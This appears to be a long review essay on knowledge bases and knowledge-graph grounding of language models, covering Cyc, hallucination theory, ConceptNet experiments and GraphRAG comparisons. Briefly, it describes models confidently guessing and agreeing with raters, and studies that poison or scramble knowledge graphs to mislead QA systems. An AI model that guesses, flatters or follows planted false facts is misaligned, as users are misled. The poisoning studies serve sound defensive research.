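Logicists thought they could write down what people know first and design the program that uses it later. This makes sense if thinking is mostly deduction, because people can then judge axioms by what follows from them. McDermott argued that most thinking is not deduction. For example, someone who finds a broken cup in a puddle of coffee concludes that somebody dropped it. That is a good guess, but it doesn't follow from the evidence, since a shelf might have collapsed. Without an account of how a program makes such guesses, nobody can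 tell whether its axioms are the right ones.

Doyle largely agreed with McDermott. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought that McDermott had not gone far enough and that he still hoped someone would find a flaw in his own reasoning. Cyc's history partly supports McDermott, because much of what made Cyc usable went into its engines and their shortcuts. His argument has less force against using logic to check a model's answers, because whether a finished answer contradicts a rule is a question of deduction, even if the model guessed the answer.

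Brian Cantwell Smith's criticism concerned what the sentences in a knowledge base mean. In 1982 he had formulated what Levesque and Brachman call the Knowledge Representation Hypothesis. It holds that an intelligent system contains structures that outsiders can read as statements of what it knows, and that these structures produce its behaviour. Levesque and Brachman illustrate it with two programs that print the colours of snow, grass and the sky. One has the colours written into its printing commands, and the other looks them up in a list of facts. They behave identically, but only the second has a knowledge base. The statements in a knowledge base need not be true, and in this example both programs give the sky's colour as yellow.

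Smith's 1991 article "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" answered Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's defence of Cyc. Smith argued that what a statement means depends on how someone uses it and in what circumstances. Human readers connect an encyclopedia's statements to the world, but a machine that is supposed to understand the encyclopedia has to make that connection itself, and adding entries will not enable it to do so. For example, "The coffee is hot" is true of one cup for a few minutes, but the sentence doesn't specify which cup or when. The meaning of a single word can also depend on context. Chaudhri and colleagues point out that "contains" means different things in "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol", and that existing formal theories have no good way to distinguish the two uses.

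Language models usually pick the right sense of a word without a hand-written rule, which weakens one part of this objection. The part about connecting words to the things present in a situation remains.

### The bitter lesson and where rules still help

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, but that general methods able to use more computing power eventually do better. His examples were chess and Go, where search and learning beat programs built on human strategy, and speech recognition and computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

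Common sense has since followed the same pattern. Researchers designed the Winograd schema challenge, a set of sentences like Lenat's about the police and the demonstrators, to test for explicit common sense. Chaudhri and colleagues acknowledge that programs without explicit common sense eventually did well on it, but they blame the test. Still, Lenat had predicted that statistics could not resolve such sentences, and on that point the evidence supports Sutton.

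Sutton's lesson is about the best way to make a system capable, though people sometimes read it more broadly. A builder can accept all of it and still want an independent check on what the system produces. Sutton's examples also include some useful hand-written knowledge. Chess programs stopped relying on human strategy, but people still wrote the rules that determine which moves are legal and who has won.

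Chaudhri and colleagues list cases where they think curated knowledge works better than learning from data, though they do not address Sutton's argument. The cases include tasks for which the necessary rules are already available, such as some kinds of spatial reasoning; work that demands accuracy and transparency, such as calculating income tax; and teaching, where precision matters. They also cite a survey in which 61.8% of respondents thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires, but this is only a poll of opinion.

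Their arithmetic example is out of date. They write that people easily beat chatbots at arithmetic because people learn rules, and they cite a 2023 study of ChatGPT. Models have since become far better at mathematics and can call a calculator for long sums. Tax is a much better example. A tax rate is correct because a legislature adopted it, so a model that has learned the rate from millions of documents can at best match the statute, and it will fall behind when the statute changes. No such authority decides whether a melted statue is still a statue. Curated rules have the clearest advantage where an institution has the power to set the rules and has already written them down.

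### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and recognising them. They prove that for a base model, one that has only learned to predict text,

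```
err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ
```

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong. err_iiv ("is it valid?") is how often the model's own probabilities misclassify statements from a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching its training text.

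If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it can't tell the true date from false ones better than chance, so err_iiv is about ½. With one right date and 364 wrong ones, |V|/|E| is tiny, and ordinary training keeps δ small. The bound is therefore close to 1, so nearly every date the model gives will be wrong.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of the error rate for a whole class of facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. A model that imitates its training text will give dates for unseen birthdays about as often as the text gives dates, with nothing to base them on.

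Developers could train this habit away afterwards, but the usual tests discourage them. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a model that is only 10% sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty in the instructions. With nine points off for a wrong answer, a model that is right with probability p can expect

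```
p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9
```

which is positive only if p is above 90%. The argument about incentives is convincing as far as it goes, though it doesn't establish how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes another source, training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

The same paper cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Such a program is in effect a small knowledge base with perfect accuracy but very poor coverage. The proof and the reply can both be right, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues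 allow the program to decline to answer.

Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess either, because a model still scores better by guessing when a search finds nothing useful. The birthday argument applies to facts without a pattern, such as dates, names and dissertation titles. A model can learn the rule about halving peanut butter from the pattern in many examples, even if nobody prints the rule. So Cyc's staff spent their time mostly on facts other than the ones a model is most likely to lack.

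### Brittleness in language models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

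Random errors explain some of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose original questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general. But each of the best five models solved at least one question in every family when given several attempts, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

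Unlike a language model, Cyc would conclude every time, given the same knowledge and question, that the melted statue was still a statue, and a person could fix the error by finding and adding the missing assertion. A language model's error may disappear on the next attempt and come back when someone rewords the question, and the model has no entry to correct. This makes its failures rarer on any one question but harder to find and rule out.

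Many of the remaining failures also have little to do with missing facts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. *TuringSpace* (2026), which tested three leading models on interactive puzzles, attributes 57.1% of failures to misreading the screen and 35.5% to faulty reasoning. The models even misread the results of their own actions. A knowledge base can hold many facts about steam without helping a model see which mugs are steaming. These failures fit Smith's complaint about connecting symbols to the world better than Lenat's diagnosis that programs know too little.

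### How much a knowledge base can remove

When the problem is a missing fact, the benefit of a knowledge base depends on four quantities. Suppose a model errs on 20% of questions. A knowledge base covers 40% of them, the system consults it correctly 90% of the time, and 95% of its entries are right. The system gives the base's answer when it consults the base correctly and the model's answer otherwise. These figures are invented to show how the quantities interact.

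```
not covered:   0.60 × 20%                        = 12.0%
covered:       0.40 × (0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 20%)   =  2.6%
total error                                      = 14.6%
```

A base with 95% accuracy has removed only about a quarter of the errors. If it covers 5% of the questions, the total falls only to 19.3%. In general,

```
reduction = coverage × correct use × (model's error on covered questions − base's error)
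```

The first example assumes that the model is equally unreliable on covered and uncovered questions. That is unlikely, because people tend to write down well-known facts, which also appear most often in a model's training data. If the model errs on only 5% of the covered questions, the bracket is zero and there is no gain. If it errs on 2%, the knowledge base makes the results worse.

| Coverage | Model's error on covered questions | Error without the base | Error with the base |
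|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 14.6% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 19.3% |
| 40% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 2% | 20% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 20% | 9.2% |

The calculation favors the knowledge base in one respect, because it assumes that a failed lookup does no harm. If every failed lookup instead led the system to repeat an entry about the wrong person, the total error rate in the first example would be 17.8% rather than 14.6%. Letting the system refuse every question outside the base would have a much larger effect, reducing wrong answers to 2.6% of all questions but leaving 60% unanswered.

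Measured gains from knowledge graphs depend on the same quantities, which a builder can estimate in advance from a sample of real questions. The last row of the table has the same coverage and accuracy as the third, but its knowledge base holds facts that the model tends to get wrong. Finding out where the model errs before choosing what to curate may therefore help more than doubling the size of the knowledge base.

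## Experiments that change the graph a model is given

When a system answers more questions correctly after a builder connects it to a knowledge graph, the facts in the graph may not be the reason, because the builder has usually also added a new component, retrained the system or reworded its prompt. A better test is to change only the graph. If most of its triples are made false and the system still answers just as well, it was not relying on those facts.

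Researchers have run tests of this kind since 2020, first on small language models connected to ConceptNet and later on large ones given encyclopedic facts, and the two sets of results look very different.

### Connecting ConceptNet to a small model

The early systems competed on CommonsenseQA, a set of 12,102 multiple-choice questions that people get right about 89% of the time. One question asks where adults use glue sticks, and the choices include a classroom, an office and a desk drawer. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *KagNet*, connected ConceptNet to BERT, an early language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. For each choice, their system worked roughly as follows:

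1. It matched words in the question and the choice to ConceptNet entries, such as "glue stick" and "office".
2. It looked for paths of up to three triples from the question's entries to the choice's entries.
3. It threw out the least plausible paths, about a third of them.
4. It turned the remaining paths into numbers and averaged them, with weights learned in training.
5. It combined the result with BERT's numbers for the same question and choice to produce a score, and the choice with the highest score became the answer.

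With BERT, ConceptNet raised accuracy on the official test from 56.7% to 58.9%. But when Lin and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model trained on much more text, ConceptNet raised accuracy on the development questions only from 77.47% to 77.56%. Switching to RoBERTa alone had added about 15 points.

KagNet also had trouble with the word "not", because it extracted the same entries from "used for hair" and "not used for hair". In *QA-GNN*, Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021) tried to fix this by adding the question to the graph as an extra point linked to every entry it mentions. Their network then passed information along the links for five rounds, so the question's wording could affect how much each entry counted. They also had the language model score each entry's relevance, since a search three links deep returns more than 400 entries on average, many of them off-topic.

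QA-GNN raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 68.7% to 73.4%, while the best earlier graph system reached 71.1%. On questions with negation, it gained 4.6 points, while KagNet had gained nothing. When asked what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair, RoBERTa alone chose "hair brush" and QA-GNN chose "art supply". Most of the improvement on negation disappeared when Yasunaga and colleagues removed the links between the question and the graph. Those links evidently helped, but the experiment left ConceptNet's facts unchanged, so it couldn't show whether the facts helped too.

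### Scrambling ConceptNet

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained two graph systems on the real ConceptNet, froze them, and then altered every triple. They tested the systems on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The results for one of the systems, MHGRN, follow.

| Graph supplied | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
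|---|---|---|
| None (language model alone) | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Real ConceptNet | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped between triples | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Relations replaced with the least plausible ones | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Links moved to other entries | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten triples deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Implausible relations picked to preserve accuracy | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| Graph component's output set to zero | 54.0% | 66.4% |

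On OpenBookQA, deleting nearly all of ConceptNet reduced a six-point gain by 0.4 points. Setting the graph component's output to zero left 4.4 points of the gain. Most of the gain therefore can't have come from ConceptNet's facts. It probably came from training, because the language model learned alongside an extra component and may have ended up with better weights.

On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, each of the simple alterations eliminated the gain. The claim in Raman and colleagues' abstract that even simple alterations can preserve performance is true only of OpenBookQA and of some film and music recommenders they also tested. On CommonsenseQA, only the alteration made by a reinforcement learning algorithm, which they rewarded for preserving accuracy, kept more than half of the gain. For example, it changed (print, Antonym, handwritten) to (print, NotDesires, handwritten). A graph can evidently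 be nonsense to a person and still be useful to the system. But the algorithm was trained to find nonsense that the system could use, so its success is weak evidence that the system ignores the graph it receives.

The same experiments cast doubt on these systems' explanations. One advertised advantage of KagNet and its successors was that users could see which paths received the most weight. Raman and colleagues showed three people the top paths from questions that MHGRN had answered correctly using the real ConceptNet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths averaged about 0.36 for making sense and 0.1 for relevance to the question. The raters agreed only slightly, so the exact figures are unreliable, but most of the paths were clearly unconvincing.

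### A system that only counts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, retrained KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN with a method that pushes unneeded weights to zero, to see how much of each model they could remove. In all three, they could discard nearly all the weights that process the identity of each ConceptNet entry without losing accuracy. The weights for the types of links were much harder to remove.

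They then built a system with about 3,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph component. It assigns a value to each kind of link, such as a UsedFor link between an entry in the question and one in the answer choice. It adds up these values across the graph and adds the total to the language model's score for that choice. This system got 74.5% on CommonsenseQA, slightly more than QA-GNN. A simple count of links, fed into a tiny network, got 74.1%.

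Counting works partly because CommonsenseQA's questions were built from ConceptNet's entries and relations, so the number and type of links between a question and a choice are a useful clue. The counter depends on ConceptNet's content in the sense that the content determines which links exist, which fits the loss of accuracy when Raman and colleagues scrambled those links. But the counter never combines two facts to reach a conclusion, as a person does in going from cars to driving to licences. Correcting a false triple would change a tally by one and usually leave the answer the same.

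### Large models and false facts

Large language models can read triples as text, so a builder can put the facts in the prompt without a separate graph component. Sui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, tested this on open-ended questions, such as why Richard Nixon chose to resign. The facts came from DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. To measure hallucination, they split each answer into individual claims and checked each claim both against Wikipedia and with Google searches.

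Without a graph, Wikipedia supported 55% of the claims made by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. With DBpedia facts in the prompt, it supported 73% to 76%, depending on whether the facts came as single triples, paths or connected pieces of the graph. In the Google check, support rose from 82% to between 89% and 91%. The share of unsupported claims without the graph was 45% in the Wikipedia check and 18% in the Google check, but in both, adding the graph reduced that share by 38% to 48%. The Wikipedia check is somewhat biased towards the graph, because DBpedia was built from Wikipedia and claims copied from it are likely to match. The Google check is less affected by this bias. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step without any facts did not help.

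Sui and colleagues then contaminated the graph in the same four ways as Raman's team, altering a growing share of the triples. The benefit shrank as they did so. When the model was given single triples or paths, the benefit disappeared once about half of the graph was wrong, or 40% when the relations had been replaced. Contamination did less harm when the model was given connected pieces of the graph. The steady decline is good evidence that the model was using the facts. If it had been responding only to the presence of a graph, false facts would have helped as much as true ones.

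People reject only about 11% of ConceptNet's everyday entries, which is below the 30% or 40% contamination at which the graph still helps. But that benefit is an average over many claims, and the model may still repeat a particular false entry every time.

### Irrelevant facts and missing facts

A search usually returns some true but irrelevant facts, and it may miss the one fact that matters. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) separated these two failures in 16 experiments with 30,841 trials. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

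The 125 questions came from two benchmarks based on Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Each question has a formal query that produces the right answer, so Canedo could identify the triples leading from the question to the answer. One triple is enough to answer which country Sungkyunkwan University is in, but harder questions require a chain of them. The prompt normally contained 50 triples, which were the ones needed for the answer plus other true facts about nearby subjects, such as the university's location in Suwon. Canedo built each set of facts from the query, so the experiment did not involve a search.

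The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit:

```
F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)
```

P is the share of words in the model's answer that are also in the right answer, and R is the share of words in the right answer that the model gave. If the model answers "Korea" when the right answer is "South Korea", P = 1 and R = ½, so F1 is 0.67.

In the first experiment, Canedo kept the chain and replaced all the other triples with triples from a different question. The score changed by 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031. The result was much the same on the 48 questions that the models could not answer without a graph, which suggests that they were not just ignoring the prompt and answering from memory.

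This suggests that builders are better off with a search that returns too much than one that returns too little. However, the experiment covered only four of the six models, and it was a fairly easy test. The chain took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so only about half of the prompt was irrelevant, and the irrelevant facts were about entirely different subjects. Facts about another university with a similar name would probably have been harder to ignore.

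The names of the relations seemed to matter. Two of the seven formats that Canedo tried gave only Wikidata's codes, such as P166 for "award received", and scored about 0.50, while the five with readable names scored at least 0.58. The formats also differed in other ways, so the names may not explain the whole gap. Still, one would expect such a gap from a model that reads each triple as a statement. Swapping relations, by contrast, did not affect the OpenBookQA systems.

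In another experiment, Canedo swapped the entire set of triples for one belonging to a different question, while allowing the models to use their own knowledge too. The score fell from 0.627 to 0.231. That looks like serious harm from misleading context, but the models scored only 0.299 with no graph at all:

```
right graph to no graph:       0.627 − 0.299 = 0.328
no graph to unrelated graph:   0.299 − 0.231 = 0.068
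```

So about five sixths of the fall came from losing the right facts. The remaining 0.068 may have come from the presence of the wrong ones, but that figure is uncertain because the runs without a graph used a differently worded prompt, which could have raised or lowered their score. The direction of the effect also varied by model. GPT-5 did better with an unrelated graph than with none (0.387 against 0.334), while Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027.

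The models' remaining correct answers with the wrong graph came from memory. With that graph, they scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer unaided and 0.006 on questions they could not. If a company grounded a model in its own private records, nearly every question would be one the model could not answer unaided. The models also gave no sign that the facts were wrong, and Canedo concludes that builders should control who can write to a knowledge base as carefully as they control what goes into a prompt.

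### The finding Canedo withdrew

An earlier version of this analysis appeared to show that graphs hurt models on harder questions. Canedo has retracted that conclusion and explains the mistake, which other researchers could easily make.

Prompts with a graph included an instruction to answer using only the provided facts. The comparison prompt had no graph, so the instruction seemed pointless and was left out. The table gives scores by the number of steps from the question to the answer. The middle row is derived from the differences that Canedo reports.

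| | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right graph, supplied facts only | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| No graph, own knowledge allowed | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| No graph, supplied facts only | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

When both prompts forbid the models to use what they already know, as in the first and third rows, the graph helps at one, two and three steps. At four steps the gain is too uncertain to count, because there are only 12 questions. The original comparison, between the first two rows, made the graph look harmful at three and four steps, and Canedo took this to mean that graphs written out as text interfere with longer chains of reasoning. But the prompt in the second row lacks the restriction, so the difference between those rows can't be attributed to the graph alone.

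The corrected comparison shows that the models use the graph, but not that adding one is worthwhile. A model restricted to the supplied facts can answer almost nothing when it receives none, so almost any relevant graph would improve its results. Builders need to know how a model with a graph compares with one that is free to use its own knowledge. When Canedo let the models use their own knowledge both with and without the graph, the graph raised scores by 0.70 at one step and 0.23 at two, made no measurable difference at three, and lowered them by 0.12 at four. These prompts also differed in wording, so the smaller differences are unreliable, but wording is very unlikely to account for 0.70.

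The poor results on harder questions may be due more to missing answers than to poor reasoning. All the questions with three or more steps came from one of the two benchmarks, and only 16 of its 43 sets of facts contained the complete answer, compared with 76 of 82 for the other. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the facts were about Alexander von Humboldt, the racing driver Jenson Button and the politician Alex Salmond. A model given such a graph is better off answering from memory, but a strict prompt prevents this.

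Canedo tried to measure how much the "only the provided facts" instruction lowers scores when the right facts are there, but could not. Only the prompt with that instruction asked for answers in a fixed format, and the scoring program had trouble with free-form answers. The instruction appeared to lower scores by 0.045 when a backup method read the free-form answers, and to raise them by 0.039 without the backup method. Both results were statistically significant.

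### Facts a model could not have learned

In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) argue that a graph helps only with facts that a model did not learn in training. They tested four OpenAI models, from the small GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2, on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They took the facts from PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases and symptoms. Both work at Samyama, whose graph database they used.

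PrimeKG made no measurable difference to any of the models. When another model wrote the database queries, GPT-5.2 went from 92.7% to 92.0% and GPT-4.1 nano from 71.3% to 72.7%. The margins of error are four to seven points, so a small benefit is still possible.

They then invented drugs and diseases, put made-up facts about them in a graph, and asked four-choice questions about those facts. Without the graph, the models got 21% to 23% right, about what guessing would give. With it, they got 99% to 100%. A further test mixed 24 textbook facts with 80 invented ones. All four models already knew every textbook fact, so the graph could not improve those answers. On the invented facts, accuracy rose from 22–33% without the graph to 100% with it. A simple program that looked up the answers without any language model also got everything right.

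The results on invented facts show how well a graph can work in ideal conditions. Every answer was in the graph, each question matched an entry, and no model had learned the facts in training. Conditions are similar at a company with a clean, complete database and users who ask only about what it covers.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's explanation for the MedQA result, that the models already knew what was in PrimeKG, is less convincing. That may be true of GPT-5.2, but GPT-4.1 nano got more than a quarter of the questions wrong and still gained almost nothing. The paper reports that 82% of the queries succeeded, but this means only that the queries returned something, and the results may often have lacked the fact needed to answer the question. MedQA questions also describe a patient and require a diagnosis, which a list of facts about drugs may not help with. Prior knowledge can't explain the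 small gain in an older result. In 2021, Yasunaga and colleagues connected a different medical graph to a model that scored just 37.2% on MedQA, and accuracy rose to 38.0%.

Canedo's results also count against drawing the line at what was in a model's training data. Wikidata is public and almost certainly part of the training data for all six models, yet on one-step questions they scored 0.17 from memory and 0.87 with memory and the graph combined. A model may be unable to recall a fact from its training data, so it is better to draw the line using its unaided answers than its training data, which developers rarely publish anyway.

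Models can also answer correctly without a graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked about 13 drugs that American regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training. Without a graph, the models picked the right drug about 84% of the time, because official drug names contain clues to what a drug does. For example, a name ending in "-penem" belongs to a class of antibiotics. The graph was clearly needed for only one drug, pivekimab sunirine, whose name gives no hint of the rare blood cancer it treats. Without it, the models got that drug right once in 12 attempts.

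### When the graph and the model disagree

Most of these experiments avoid direct conflict between the graph and what the model learned in training. Facts about an invented drug, or about a subject unrelated to the question, don't contradict what the model has learned about the question's subject. The hard case is a graph that gives one date for a battle when the model's training strongly favours another.

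Canedo cites three earlier studies. Wu and colleagues found that models followed a retrieved text over their own knowledge about 60% of the time. Xie and colleagues found that models stuck to what they had memorized in more than 80% of cases when the subject was well known. Zhao and colleagues planted false triples designed to mislead a system that answers from a knowledge graph, and its F1 fell from 70% to 38%. These results suggest that correcting a knowledge base may not change a model's answer about a famous subject, while a false entry can easily change its answer about an obscure one.

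Telling a model to use only the supplied facts makes it rely more on the graph, whether its own memory is right or wrong. The instruction therefore makes sense only where the graph is more reliable than the model's memory.

### Why the early and recent results differ

Part of the difference comes from how the models receive the graph. KagNet and QA-GNN converted triples into numbers, and a component trained on several thousand questions had to learn how to use them. The training did not require it to treat a triple as a statement that could be true or false, and counting links was enough to reach nearly all of the achievable accuracy. A large model has already learned from ordinary text what "country" and "award received" mean before it is given any triples.

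The questions also differ. A single triple can answer which country a university is in, but it seldom settles a commonsense question. People use glue in classrooms and keep it in desk drawers, so ConceptNet could truthfully link glue to every answer choice. The word "adults" in the question makes "office" the best answer, but a triple about where people find glue doesn't include who is using it.

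The graphs also differed in whether they held the answer. Canedo built each set of facts around the chain that leads to the answer, and Mandarapu and Kunkunuru wrote questions to match their invented graph. The systems that used ConceptNet relied on whatever facts volunteers had entered. When the graph in the recent studies is not matched to the question, as with PrimeKG and the facts about the wrong Alexander, it helps large models less or not at all, too.

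These studies can't show which of the three differences matters most, because all three changed at about the same time. Giving a current model ConceptNet, and then scrambling the graph as Raman and colleagues did, would help separate the effect of the model from that of the facts. A builder can run a smaller version on any product by changing a fact that the product is supposed to get from its knowledge base, such as a shop's closing time, in a test copy and asking again. If the answer stays the same, the product wasn't getting it from the knowledge base.

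## Comparisons of graph retrieval, text retrieval and no retrieval

Most builders who want to ground a model start with a collection of documents. They can search the text directly, or they can have a model turn it into a graph and search the graph, which costs much more. Five comparisons from 2025 and 2026 tested whether the graph leads to better answers. It often does when a question depends on facts in several documents, but some of the published gains are due in large part to weak baselines or unreliable scoring.

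### One question, two searches

Suppose someone asks where the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature was born. The answer is split between two documents. A news report names Jon Fosse as the winner, and an older biography, which doesn't mention the prize, gives his birthplace as Haugesund, Norway.

Text retrieval works roughly like this:

1. In advance, a program cuts the documents into chunks of a few hundred tokens. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists.
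2. When the question arrives, the program converts it into numbers too, without identifying the people or things it mentions.
3. The program compares the question with every chunk and selects the most similar ones, often ten.
4. It copies these chunks into the prompt.
5. The model reads the prompt and answers.

The third step is the most likely to fail here. The news report closely matches the question, but so do reports on other years' winners and articles about where other laureates grew up. The biography may not rank in the top ten, in which case the model can identify Fosse as the winner but has to guess his birthplace.

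Graph retrieval handles the same question differently:

1. In advance, a model reads each chunk and writes triples, such as (2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, awarded to, Jon Fosse) and (Jon Fosse, born in, Haugesund). A program merges entries for the same thing, such as "Fosse" and "Jon Fosse".
2. When the question arrives, the program picks out the prize and finds its entry in the graph.
3. It follows links from the prize to Fosse and from Fosse to Haugesund.
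4. Fosse's entry also links to plays, translators and publishers, so the program ranks everything it has reached and keeps the best.
5. It puts the selected triples, or the chunks they came from, in the prompt, and the model answers.

The program can reach the biography through Fosse, so the biography no longer has to resemble the question. But the graph may not contain the answer. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) found that graphs extracted by GPT-4o-mini contained only about 66% of the answers to two standard sets of questions. The program also can't reach the biography this way if it fails to merge "Fosse" with "Jon Fosse". In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that without any merging, graph retrieval is equivalent to text retrieval, because the triples from each chunk aren't connected to those from other chunks.

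Even when the graph contains the answer, the search may not reach it. Liu and Wei (2026), in *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, traced the errors of LinearRAG, an earlier graph method. In 66% of its wrong answers on HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles, LinearRAG had found the intermediate entity (Fosse, in the example) but not the passage with the answer. In another 16% it had not found the intermediate entity either, a failure that accounted for 82.5% of the errors on medical questions. LinearRAG moves between entities through sentences that resemble the question, so it can miss the biography for the same reason a text search does.

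### Three things called a knowledge graph

Researchers use the term "knowledge graph" for sources that have little in common except their format. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, holds encyclopedic facts, often with references. ConceptNet and ATOMIC hold everyday knowledge, much of it from volunteers and crowd workers. Other graphs hold statements that a model extracted from documents, usually without human review.

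Writers can easily use evidence about one kind of knowledge graph to support claims about another. GraphRAG, which Microsoft researchers introduced, normally runs on a graph that a model has extracted. Dolci and colleagues credit it with reducing hallucinations, but they describe knowledge graphs as verified facts from trustworthy sources.

All five comparisons use graphs built automatically from documents, so they are at best indirect evidence about Wikidata or ConceptNet. Such a graph contains only facts from the documents, apart from any that the model added by mistake. Any improvement in answers over searching the same documents must therefore come from finding or arranging the facts better. This means the comparisons test ways of searching much more than the value of having a knowledge base.

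### Which questions graphs help with

Han and colleagues used the same chunks and the same answer-writing model for every method, usually Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Natural Questions consists mostly of questions that one passage can answer, while HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG usually require several. The first two columns give F1, the measure of word overlap that Canedo used, and the last gives accuracy.

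| What the model receives | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks found by text search | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0% |
| Chunks found through a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3% |
| Entities, relations and detailed summaries (GraphRAG, local) | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0% |
| Broad summaries only (GraphRAG, global) | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4% |
| Triples with their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5% |
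| Triples alone | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2% |

Text search did best on single-fact questions, and HippoRAG2 was about three points better on the other two sets. Most of HippoRAG2's gain on MultiHop-RAG came from questions about the order of events, where it scored 49.9% and text search scored 30.7%. The two approaches also made different mistakes. On MultiHop-RAG, GraphRAG's local search was right and text search wrong on 13.6% of questions, and the reverse was true on 11.6%. Giving a larger Llama model the results of both searches improved on the better single search by 6.4%.

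Triples alone did badly everywhere, partly because so many answers were missing from the graph. HippoRAG2 uses its graph to find chunks and then gives the model the original text. LinearRAG and NexusRAG, Liu and Wei's own method, use graphs that record which entities appear in which sentences and passages, but not relations such as "born in". This kind of graph is more like a book's index than like Cyc or ConceptNet, and it gave the best results in Liu and Wei's tests.

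Liu and Wei also tested GPT-4o-mini with no retrieval, a condition missing from most of the other comparisons. The table shows the percentage of answers that a model judge marked correct against a reference answer.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 40.2 | 31.4 | 15.8 | 42.1 |
| Text search, five passages | 58.6 | 43.0 | 29.6 | 61.7 |
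| HippoRAG2 | 64.3 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 60.8 |
| LinearRAG | 69.5 | 65.0 | 38.2 | 65.3 |
| NexusRAG | 72.9 | 68.7 | 41.0 | 73.9 |

Any reasonable retrieval was much better than none. The questions in the first three sets all require several facts, and on those sets the three graph methods in the table beat text search. Other graph methods did not, and two of them scored lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA than GPT-4o-mini did with no retrieval. The designers of a method are also likely to find that it wins, and the text search returned only five passages. Liu and Wei also tried two newer models, but not with text search, so their results don't show whether a graph still beats text search when a newer model writes the answers.

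*When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares text search with seven graph methods on old novels and medical guidelines. On the novels, text search scored 60.9% on questions about a single fact, and the best graph method scored 60.1%. The best graph method scored higher than text search on questions that connect several facts (53.4% to 42.9%) and on questions that ask for a summary (64.4% to 51.3%). On the guidelines, its lead was only about three points for connecting facts and two for summaries. Microsoft's GraphRAG scored 38.6% on single-fact questions about the guidelines, compared with 64.7% for text search.

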